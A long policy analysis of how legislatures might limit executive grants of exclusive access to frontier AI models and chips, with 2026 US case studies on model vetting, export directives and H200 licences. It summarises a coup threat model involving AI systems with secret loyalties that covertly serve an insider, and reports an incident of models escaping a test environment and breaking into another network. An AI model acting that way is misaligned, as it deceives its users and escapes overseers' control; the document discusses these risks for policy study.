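# How legislatures can limit exclusive control over frontier AI models and computing power granted by the executive

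## What exclusive control over AI models and compute means, and why it is disputed

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A few companies build these models, using specialised chips that fill very large data centres. Governments have begun to influence who may use the models and who may buy, rent or house the chips. Sometimes they give one company, one agency or a closed list of partners a privilege that others may not have. The executive branch usually grants this privilege, and the legislature may want to limit it. How far it can do so depends a good deal on what the executive has granted.

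In July 2026, two unnamed people told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies got the newest AI models, a choice that the developers Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied giving approvals for releases, according to the same report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). In November, the Democrats, the opposition party, won majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the incoming majority's promises to investigate AI companies, the chipmaker Nvidia and the chip trade.

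### Chips, data centres and finished models

Training a frontier model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well, and only specialised chips do this fast enough. Governments can restrict access to these chips through export controls, which require official permission to send goods, software or technology abroad or to release it to foreign nationals. The chips are of little use without a data centre, a building with power, cooling and fast connections between thousands of processors. Some developers rent data-centre capacity from large cloud providers, companies that own data centres big enough to train frontier models. Chips and data centres together supply compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models.

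Customers normally use a finished model by sending requests over the internet to machines that the developer controls, without holding the weights. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model on other machines and try to remove its safeguards.

Frontier AI models require expensive computing power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and they think data centres could cost hundreds of billions. Whoever controls the supply of chips or data centre sites therefore has a large influence over who can build a frontier model.

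Compute also determines how much a user can do with a finished model. Davidson and colleagues make a rough calculation from a forecast that the largest AI company of 2030 will command about 10²³ operations per second, and from estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI by then gets as much out of each operation as a brain does, which is a large assumption, the company could run the equivalent of between a million and ten billion human workers at once. Equal access to a model need not mean equal power, because a rival with the same model and a thousandth of the compute can run only a thousandth as many workers.

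Models also affect compute. Developers use their models to write software that trains later ones and to help design chips, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), and the leading company may be the most able to extend its lead. A law that opened a model to everybody but left nearly all the compute with one holder would do little to reduce that holder's advantage.

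### What a grant is

A legislature passes statutes, approves spending and questions officials. An executive carries out the statutes, issues licences, signs contracts, runs the agencies and the armed forces, and talks to companies every day. Much of its power is delegated authority, meaning that a statute granted the power and a later statute can narrow or withdraw it. Some executives also draw powers directly from a constitution, and the legislature has less room to limit those. The US executive order on AI security of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by citing "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". That phrase names no statute, so it does not show which kind of power the president was using.

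A grant is any act of the executive, formal or informal, that gives someone use of a resource on terms others do not have. An export licence, a government contract for a block of computing time and a place on a list of approved customers can all be grants. Informal grants are easy to miss. Under the June order, developers are invited to let the government examine new models before release. The order describes this as voluntary, but *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from RUSI, a London defence and security think tank, warns that a government can also command what companies now offer voluntarily. Anthropic's choice of the first partners for its Mythos model, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, was not a grant because no official made it.

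A legislature that wants to limit the executive does not always want wider access. Lau and colleagues report that members of Congress pushed in late 2026 for stricter controls on chip exports than the administration had imposed. Their complaint was that the executive was letting too many people have the chips.

### Five forms of control

People use "exclusive access" for at least five different arrangements.

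- Sole use is exclusive control in the strict sense: one holder, or a closed list of holders, may use the resource and everyone else stays out. A developer that runs a new model for its own staff and offers it to nobody outside has sole use of it, a practice that Stix and colleagues call internal deployment.
- Earlier use gives the holder a head start. Members of a US "trusted partner" programme get the most advanced models before the public does, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.
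- Larger or less restricted use means more computing time, or a version with fewer safeguards. Employees of AI companies work with "helpful-only" models that have few safety guardrails, while the public later gets a more restricted version, as Davidson and colleagues describe.
- Approval power over access is the power to decide who else may use a resource, whether or not its holder uses it. OpenAI said in June 2026 that its GPT-5.6 Sol model would go only to customers whom the Trump administration had approved, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.
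- Denial to a named party shuts out one person or institution and leaves the rest alone. The administration asked American developers not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, and later reversed itself, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

Earlier, larger and less restricted use are kinds of privileged access, which favours the holder without shutting others out entirely. If earlier use has no end date, however, it is sole use by a closed list. A single arrangement can contain several forms of exclusive control. In the GPT-5.6 Sol release, the administration held approval power and the approved customers got earlier use, so a law against the customers' head start would not have changed the administration's power.

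### The case for limits

Davidson and colleagues make the fullest argument for limits in a report that the research institute Forethought published in April 2025. They fear that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power over a country, including an established democracy. They are concerned about systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and they acknowledge that AI in early 2025 fell far short of this.

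Anyone who wants to seize a state today needs soldiers, officials and workers to go along, and any of them may refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe three risk factors that could weaken this protection. Leaders could staff the army and the civil service with AI systems that obey one person, which the report calls singular loyalty. Someone inside an AI company could train systems that appear to serve their users while covertly working for him, and those systems could pass their secret loyalty on to the ones they help to build. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to capabilities that nobody else can match. Their reasoning about exclusive access goes roughly like this:

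1. Sufficiently advanced AI will help directly with taking power, for instance by inventing weapons, breaking into military systems or finding the gaps in a constitution.
2. If many actors had such AI, they could keep one another in check. The danger lies in the gap between the holder and everyone else.
3. The number of leading developers will probably shrink. Training costs keep rising, the first company to automate AI research may leave its rivals behind, and a government may merge competing projects into one for the sake of security.
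4. The remaining developers will hold back their strongest models, at least for a while. That delay was a matter of months in 2025, but a few months could mean a very wide gap once AI speeds up AI research.
5. Access will narrow inside each developer too. Rules that keep dangerous capabilities from the staff may not bind the chief executive, and a head of state can demand access on national security grounds. Once AI systems do the research, human researchers no longer need access for their work.
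6. A few people could therefore end up with much stronger capabilities than anyone else, and might be able to hide the fact.

Exclusive access would also make both kinds of loyalty easier to achieve. A chief executive could use it to plant secret loyalties that auditors with weaker tools would miss, and a president could use it to get advice on how to bring obedient systems into the army.

This argument is a series of forecasts that relies on invented scenarios where data is lacking, and some steps look stronger than others. On the shrinking number of developers, Davidson and colleagues point out that by April 2025 only three companies had ever led GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. But RUSI reports that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have since made up much of the gap with the best closed models, including in hacking, although closed models are still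 better at the hardest tasks. If that continues, the holder of a closed model may never gain the long lead that the argument depends on.

In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson thought that a head of state with an army of obedient machines could carry out a coup with nothing else, but found it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access to AI alone would be enough. He said the most obvious use of exclusive access would be to get such machines deployed. He also observed that AI companies have exclusive access by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene substantially in development to obtain it. Limits on executive grants can therefore make it harder for the government to gain exclusive access, but they do not affect the access companies already have.

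Davidson and colleagues want to avoid leaving any capability with a single holder, but they accept a good deal of restriction short of that. They propose sharing capabilities among several institutions, with the breadth of access depending on the capability. Strategic and general intellectual capabilities should go to the public where possible. Hacking capabilities should go first to those who secure critical systems and only later to others. Employees and outside auditors should both have the capabilities that speed up AI research, so that no one can use them to hide a secret loyalty from everybody else. Military capabilities should stay with few users, while several government bodies, including the legislature, oversee the work. If a developer will not share a capability at all, outsiders should at least be able to monitor its use.

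### The case for exclusivity

A model that can find unknown software flaws helps both defenders, who want to repair them, and attackers, who want to exploit them. Repairs take time because someone has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. Releasing the model to everyone at once therefore favours attackers, and giving defenders a few weeks' head start may reverse that advantage. Anthropic warned in 2026 that its Mythos model was good at finding such flaws, and O'Brien links US officials' growing worry to that warning. The June order set up a framework for vetting models for up to 30 days before release. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives priority to the cyber defence of national security, military and civilian federal systems. The Congressional Research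 Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

Anthropic reported, in an account RUSI cites, that a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025, using a commercially available model with its own software built around it. The group did this without privileged access, and RUSI concludes that tooling and human skill matter a great deal alongside the model. Open-weight models are also improving, so restricting the best closed model gives defenders only as much time as attackers need to get something nearly as good elsewhere.

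Theft of the weights is a separate danger, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. Theft is harder when the weights are kept at fewer sites, fewer people may copy them, and security is tighter. Davidson and colleagues concede that a single centralised project could protect weights better than several competing ones, and that it might also ease the race between developers and allow more investment in safety. They still oppose centralisation unless other risks make it necessary. Ordinary customers never receive the weights, so preventing theft is a much stronger reason to limit who may store and copy a model than to limit who may send it questions.

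A government may also need secrecy when explaining a restriction would reveal a weakness in its own networks or what it knows of an enemy's plans. Under the June order, a classified threshold determines which models the government may preview. RUSI objects that outsiders cannot see the criteria, and contrasts the order with the EU's AI Act, which gives the EU's AI Office a published statutory basis for demanding information and evaluating models. The European example is a fair answer to the broadest claims for secrecy. A government can conceal a test result, or the flaw that prompted a restriction, and still publish who may restrict access, under what power, and how to appeal.

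The last argument for executive control is speed. An official can sign a letter in an afternoon, whereas Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026 and was out of session until after the elections, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A danger that surfaced that week could not have waited for a statute. But fast action can be clumsy. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June, the company cut off all its customers to comply. And while an emergency justifies stopping something immediately, keeping it stopped after there has been time to deliberate needs a separate justification. CNA reports that a draft bill from Anthropic, which has a stake in the outcome, would have the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a model, on proof of an imminent risk of more than $1 billion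 in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Whether or not those thresholds are right, the draft is evidence that a legislature can write an emergency power with defined limits.

### What each side has to show

Someone who relies on the coup argument has to show that a particular grant gives its holder a lead that others cannot soon match, and that the holder could use this lead against the institutions that check its power. They also have to say who would get access instead, and why those people would not misuse it. Someone who defends exclusivity has to name the danger and explain why giving access to the people left out would increase it. The duration is usually harder to justify, because most of the security arguments support a restriction lasting weeks, and the restriction may well last longer.

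The coup argument is strongest when one holder has sole use of a model. The cyber argument barely supports sole use, because defending a country's networks requires many defenders to have the tool. Keeping the model's weights secure is the only good reason to limit access to so few. When a holder merely gets to use the model earlier than others, the cyber argument outweighs the coup argument. A 30-day preview currently gives little opportunity to seize power, although it would matter more if AI research sped up as Davidson and colleagues expect.

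Less restricted use is harder to judge in general. Vetted defenders may need a model that does not refuse to look for flaws, but the same model, used with no record and a large share of the compute, is the danger described in the coup argument. Whether denying access to a named party is a concern depends on the party. Excluding an independent tester such as Britain's institute removes a check on power, while excluding a hostile intelligence service does not.

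Neither argument fits approval power well. Someone can hold this power without ever using the model, and Davidson and colleagues would themselves allow regulation that requires approval before certain dangerous deployments. RUSI raises a better objection by asking who sets the tiers of access, by what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. Trusted-partner status is worth money, and a company that bargains alone with the government has little leverage to refuse the government's other requests. The security case can justify vetting users before they get a dangerous capability, but it does not obviously justify letting one office choose them by unpublished rules. OpenAI complied with such a process in June but said that it did not want it to become the long-term default.

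## Identifying a grant of model access: the United States in 2026

The process OpenAI accepted in June grew out of an executive order President Trump had signed about three weeks earlier. Between June and August, officials influenced access to new models by issuing a binding directive, making requests and, if unnamed sources are right, approving lists of customers. Hardly any of these acts looks like a grant on paper. Anyone tracing them has to work from letters, company statements and press reports, some much more reliable than others.

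### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued on 2 June, gave the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) 60 days to design a voluntary framework for new models. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's signals intelligence service, decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer that joins the framework gives the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

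The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Trump set no limit on how long this head start can last, so it could become exclusive access.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after release. The order went further by giving officials a share of the power to approve which partners would also get early access.

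Trump also specified, in the last paragraph of the order's section on frontier models, that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement. Officials therefore cannot cite that section as their authority for licensing a model, but they may still use any powers they already had, and a later clause expressly preserves agencies' statutory authority. Another clause denies everyone a right to sue under the order, so a company left off the partner list would need some other legal ground for a complaint.

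### The directive of 12 June

Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers against Anthropic. The dispute began over Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public, and extended to a related model, Mythos 5. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak in Fable 5, a trick for getting round the model's safeguards. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw both models voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify a recall.

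Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then signed a directive, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic would need a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

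This step is the easiest to examine because Lutnick named his legal authority. He cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm analysis, calls this use of the powers novel. It and other analyses identify several weaknesses.

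Most of the argument is about whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the department's rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as an export, but only if someone "releases" it. A Fable user never receives the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department's export bureau did not treat remote use of software as an export. It also cites a pending bill that would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau doesn't already have it.

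The department could answer that access might leak the technology itself, because a foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on this argument. The rule on releases within the United States leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. The same reasoning would leave ordinary use of a model uncontrolled, even though a determined company could distil it.

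Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies. But the military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, and Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, including Canadians. Legion LegalTech, a customer with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, although the limits on court review of export controls make such suits hard to win.

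Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House also questioned the department's procedure. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), they asked twelve questions, including whether he had followed the statute's process for identifying an emerging technology, which involves other agencies and public notice, and whether the department had held all models to the same standard. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, as S&P Global (2026) reported. His testimony does not settle whether the law allowed the department to skip that review.

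Whether the department applied equal standards matters for judging who benefited. Anthropic claimed that other models on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in making that claim, but if it was right, the department took one company's product off the market and left a comparable one from its main competitor on sale.

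On 12 June, Lutnick denied all foreigners access to two models and gave no one new access. The licence requirement also gave him the power to approve any exceptions. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users.

### How the ban became a grant

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Lau and her co-authors, the partners were roughly 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and national laboratories. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

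This letter is the clearest grant in the sequence, although it takes the form of an exemption. Exempting some organisations from a general ban gives them something that their competitors cannot get. For the next few days, the listed organisations were the only ones outside Anthropic with access to Mythos 5, and Lutnick had the power to approve the list.

Lutnick's list also determined which American organisations got Mythos 5 back at all. This went beyond the list's legal basis, because export law restricts foreigners, and on paper he was only deciding which partners could let their foreign staff use the model. Anthropic described the result as government approval to deploy the model to a set of US organisations.

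The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Officials had at first told WIRED magazine that Anthropic must guarantee that nobody could get round its safeguards, which security experts thought might be impossible. The final terms were looser. DW, citing a letter that Reuters had seen, reports that Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and deal with security risks. Anthropic also built a safeguard against the particular jailbreak.

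Lutnick wrote that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if the company breaks its commitments. The department had therefore ended the denial but kept its approval power, though it was no longer using it. A search in July for restrictions in force on Fable 5 would have found none, yet before changing the model's safeguards, Anthropic still had to consider what Lutnick might do.

### GPT-5.6: a grant by request

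OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the day of Lutnick's second letter. It had intended an open launch, but released the model to about 20 partners instead. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the company did this at the government's request, but does not name a legal power behind it.

The public record of who made the request depends on unnamed people. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) traces it to the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, two White House offices that don't issue licences. But Axios also reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to Lutnick about the model two days before the launch, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Twelve days earlier, Lutnick had stopped a competitor's model with a letter.

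Accounts differ on whether the government had the power to approve the partners or was only notified of them. OpenAI said in its announcement only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. According to Quartz (2026), however, Altman told his staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The memo is probably the better guide, since Altman had little reason to invent a government veto when writing to his own employees, but it reached the public through a leak.

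The partners had GPT-5.6 for only thirteen days before the public did. The administration gave OpenAI approval on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and the public got the model the next day. The case for giving defenders a head start can easily justify one of that length.

The reason for restricting the whole family is less obvious. GPT-5.6 came in three versions, and only the largest, Sol, was OpenAI's new flagship. OpenAI describes the middle one, Terra, as performing about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on the market. OpenAI also reports that all three versions improved at hacking when given more time to reason, which may justify restricting them all. But without published criteria, a rival or a member of Congress cannot check whether officials held Terra back because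 of a measured danger or only because it was part of the same release.

### Gold Eagle and the customer lists

On 14 July the administration launched Gold Eagle, the cybersecurity clearinghouse that Trump had called for in the June order. The White House (2026) describes it as a system for government and industry to receive reports of software flaws, check them and coordinate repairs, using existing authorities and resources. The announcement does not mention approving anyone's customers.

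The same week, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to choose who got new models. Quartz's account of the story attributes the claim about Gold Eagle specifically to one unnamed person, who said that the programme would decide which partners could join a model's launch and that companies would need Washington's agreement first. This would apply to lists that the companies had drawn up themselves, including Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent for its own cybersecurity model, Daybreak. A White House official replied that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

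Both accounts could be partly true. Trump's order puts the clearinghouse and the joint selection of trusted partners in separate sections but gives both jobs to the same three departments. Someone dealing with those officials might easily attribute to Gold Eagle a power they were exercising under the section on trusted partners, though this explanation is a guess. If the source was right, in July officials took the power to approve access, and Anthropic's choice of partners, which had been purely private, became a grant. If the public documents are complete, Gold Eagle did not give or remove anyone's access to a model. A legislator should not draft a bill on the assumption that Gold Eagle approves customers, but could fairly summon its officials to ask whether it does.

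### The unpublished framework of August

On 4 August, White House staff met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies to go through the voluntary framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cites three unnamed people as saying that the White House did not plan to publish it. Trump had ordered the benchmarking process to be classified, but he had not ordered secrecy for the rest of the framework, which would include the rules on who may become a trusted partner.

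The reported contents come from unnamed people too. Axios' *Scoop* gives the fullest account:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither of those terms clearly.
- It leaves out open models.
- During the government's 30 days, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit their own employees' access.
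- Officials from several parts of the government would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

A developer normally has sole use of its model before release. If the report is accurate, the framework would limit its employees' access for up to a month of that time, while officials used the model freely. The effect depends on what "limited" means. If a few engineers keep working with the model, the government merely gets to use it earlier than the public. If hardly any do, the government comes close to sole use, under rules that the public cannot read. A legislature that welcomes logs and limits on the developer's staff might still want to know who on the government's side has access and whether anyone logs their use.

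Secrecy also affects competitors. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports a fear among smaller and open-source developers that customers will come to prefer closed models with apparent government approval. Developers left out of the framework avoid a review, but they may also lack an unofficial mark of quality. According to Nolan, the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but their agreement is weak evidence that it was fair to those outside. It was also unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

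### Releases after August

Later releases show no sign of a new directive like the one of 12 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale on 1 September but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. Fable 5.2 was also on general sale by the end of the year, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*.

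Mythos 5.1 is a good test of the method. Its partners had privileged access regardless of who chose them. That access was a government grant if officials had to approve each partner, but not if Anthropic vetted them alone, as it had for the first Mythos partners in the spring.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press reported as a promise to "self-police". As reported, the accord does not give anyone access to models.

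### Licensing or cooperation

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together amount to one. The administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, though no statute expressly gives it that job. The Center worries that secret rules would allow favouritism. A president could name his own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other party's. He could also delay a company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which his family had invested. The Center offers no evidence that either has happened. Publishing the rules and the list of partners would make both abuses much harder to hide.

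The White House responds that companies take part voluntarily. That was plainly untrue on 12 June, when Anthropic faced criminal penalties. Whether it has been true since depends on how freely a company can refuse a request, and the record contains one clear refusal. Officials asked Amodei to withdraw two models, he refused, and a binding order followed. At the time, the administration was also trying to have Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk to the Pentagon. Every developer that later received a request could see what had happened to Anthropic after it refused.

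Fear of the Commerce Department is a likely motive for OpenAI's compliance, but the timing alone does not establish it, and the Center goes too far in treating the compliance as proof that the threat worked. Axios's source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown. OpenAI also had other reasons to cooperate, such as wanting a say in the framework that officials were then writing.

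"De facto licensing" also sounds broader than what the sources describe. Open models are apparently outside the framework, and many companies with less advanced systems will probably never come under it. The phrase fits closed models from the leading developers reasonably well. Not everyone who uses it is a partisan. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, used almost the same words in August. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, complained in June that the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". Ball was about to join OpenAI, so he too had an interest.

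Five Democratic senators took a more careful position in a letter on 3 August (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They accepted that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns. They also cited a July incident, in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network, as a reason the government could not stay passive. But they objected to opaque and unpredictable decisions, and argued that an executive using power delegated by Congress must keep Congress informed.

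They sent the administration nine requests and asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Several cover information any permit applicant would expect to have: the standards, the legal authority, the responsible officials, the criteria for lifting a restriction and the way to appeal. Others concern outside experts, disruption to customers and allies, and whether sudden restrictions push buyers towards Chinese models.

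The seventh request addresses informal power best. The senators asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a developer, "formally or informally", to change a model, including when they raise the possibility of export controls if the developer refuses. They also asked how officials record those instructions under public records laws. An honest answer would reveal grants and conditions communicated only by phone. Officials could answer the other eight requests in full without disclosing these, because an official who regards a conversation as voluntary cooperation would not list it as a restriction.

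### Recognising a grant that no document calls one

An investigator who suspects an unlabelled grant can work through these checks:

1. Compare the launch that the company planned with the one that took place. If the list of users shrank after officials called, find out who called and what they asked for.
2. Establish whether the company could add a customer without waiting for an answer. If it had to wait, someone in government holds approval power, whatever either side calls it.
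3. Read every exemption from a ban as a possible grant, and look for organisations in the same position that did not get one.
4. Look at who else took part in the conversation. A request from an office with no power to compel means more when an official who has that power is also involved.
5. Find out what happened to the last company that refused.
6. When officials lift a restriction, get the letter that lifted it. Commitments and reserved rights may keep the approval power alive.
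7. Note the source for each finding: a signed document, a company's public statement, a leaked memo or an unnamed person. Signed documents and public statements can support a bill, while a claim from one unnamed person is a reason to demand records or call a witness.

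## Identifying a grant of chips, computing capacity or sites

Chips and data centres are physical, so an official who favours one holder of compute usually has to sign something, such as a licence, lease or share purchase. These grants are easier to find than a phone call about a model launch, but harder to measure, because a signed permission may never lead to a working chip. The American licensing of Nvidia's H200 chip for sale to China has the fullest record.

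### The H200 decision

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, issues the licences. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China with a presumption of denial, which came close to a ban. The best AI chip Chinese companies could legally import was Nvidia's H20. The H200 is almost six times as powerful, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025).

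On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 chip to "approved customers" in China and that the US government would take 25 percent. Officials would choose the customers, so the market would not be open to everyone.

A rule of January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to BIS, an exporter must show that the sale will not reduce the chip production available to American customers and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips. The rule's text (Federal Register, 2026) keeps the presumption of denial for chips that go to China directly from a third country. Nvidia has its H200s made in Taiwan, so it must bring them to the United States first, which later let the government collect its 25 percent there.

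BIS had issued the first licence by March. Senior Democrats Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks read it but could not describe it because of disclosure restrictions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026). By mid-May, BIS had approved about ten Chinese buyers, each for up to 75,000 chips, and a handful of distributors, including Lenovo and Foxconn, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). A New York Times investigation published in November, which Lau and colleagues summarise, counted about two dozen approved companies. That count includes server assemblers, and the list had grown since May.

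Officials also had discretion over how quickly they approved applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people as saying that Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Speeding up approvals is not favouritism in itself, but a pending application shuts an applicant out as fully as a refusal does.

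### Who received the approvals

On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published normally confidential licensing records for the H200 and its AMD equivalent, the MI325X, from December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had asked to ship about 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved 879,868, roughly a quarter. Of 54 applications, BIS had approved 21, rejected one, returned nine without a decision and left 23 under review, according to a Russian-language account of the records, *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026). Five of the returned applications covered more than 1.1 million chips for ByteDance, TikTok and Alibaba data centres in Southeast Asia.

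| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of all approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| DiDi | 99,780 | 11.3% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| All others | 362,088 | 41.2% |

Tencent and Alibaba drew the most attention and together held 225,000 approvals, about a quarter of the total. ByteDance held as many as Tencent, and these two largest buyers together held about a third. The four largest held 54 percent.

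Tencent's approved total is about twice the reported ceiling of 75,000 chips. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Tencent was approved to buy 75,000 chips from Nvidia and a subsidiary about the same number from AMD. The ceiling seems to have applied to each chipmaker's sales separately. To cap what one buyer may hold, a legislature would have to count the chips that all suppliers sell to the buyer and its subsidiaries.

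Only the approved companies could lawfully import the H200 into China, so the licences gave them privileged access compared with their Chinese competitors. The licences gave them no advantage over American companies, which could buy H200s and Nvidia's newer chips without a licence.

Critics pointed out that Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to China's military, but only Tencent was on it when BIS approved the licences. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that the other three joined the list in June 2026, after appearing briefly in February on a version that the Pentagon withdrew. Being on the list does not bar a company from receiving exports, so the approvals broke no rule in that respect, but Tencent's approval still calls for an explanation.

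### Approved, shipped and usable chips

As of 11 May, none of the 879,868 chips had shipped. Chinese companies had held back after guidance from their own government, which insists on approving each H200 purchase separately, in addition to the required American licence.

ByteDance and Tencent received the first sizeable deliveries in the summer, about 10,000 H200s each, according to a Financial Times story relayed in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Together, these were just over 2 percent of the chips BIS had approved by May. Beijing wanted most of the remaining chips to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity for them. Nvidia reportedly held about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. Running them all would take roughly 625 megawatts, and Hong Kong's data centres have about 581 in total. Nvidia told Reuters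 that it has since stopped shipping H200s to China (*US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026).

The number of chips approved is the best measure of what the executive granted and to whom. The number shipped is what the buyer owns, and the number usable, limited by power and data-centre space, is what it can train a model with. In May, Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips but had none of them, so treating approvals as compute would have overstated its capacity. Counting only deliveries would have missed the grant itself, since BIS had already chosen the winners and they could take up their allowances later. A law could limit any of the three numbers, but each needs its own records. Licence files show approvals, customs and company records show shipments, and only an inspection or a reliable report from the data centre shows use.

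### The charge for a licence

The government's share began with the H20, a weaker chip. In August 2025 Trump agreed to license it for China if Nvidia paid 15 percent of the revenue. Former officials immediately questioned the deal, because the 2018 act forbids any fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence. One BIS official noted that the licences did not mention the payment, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025).

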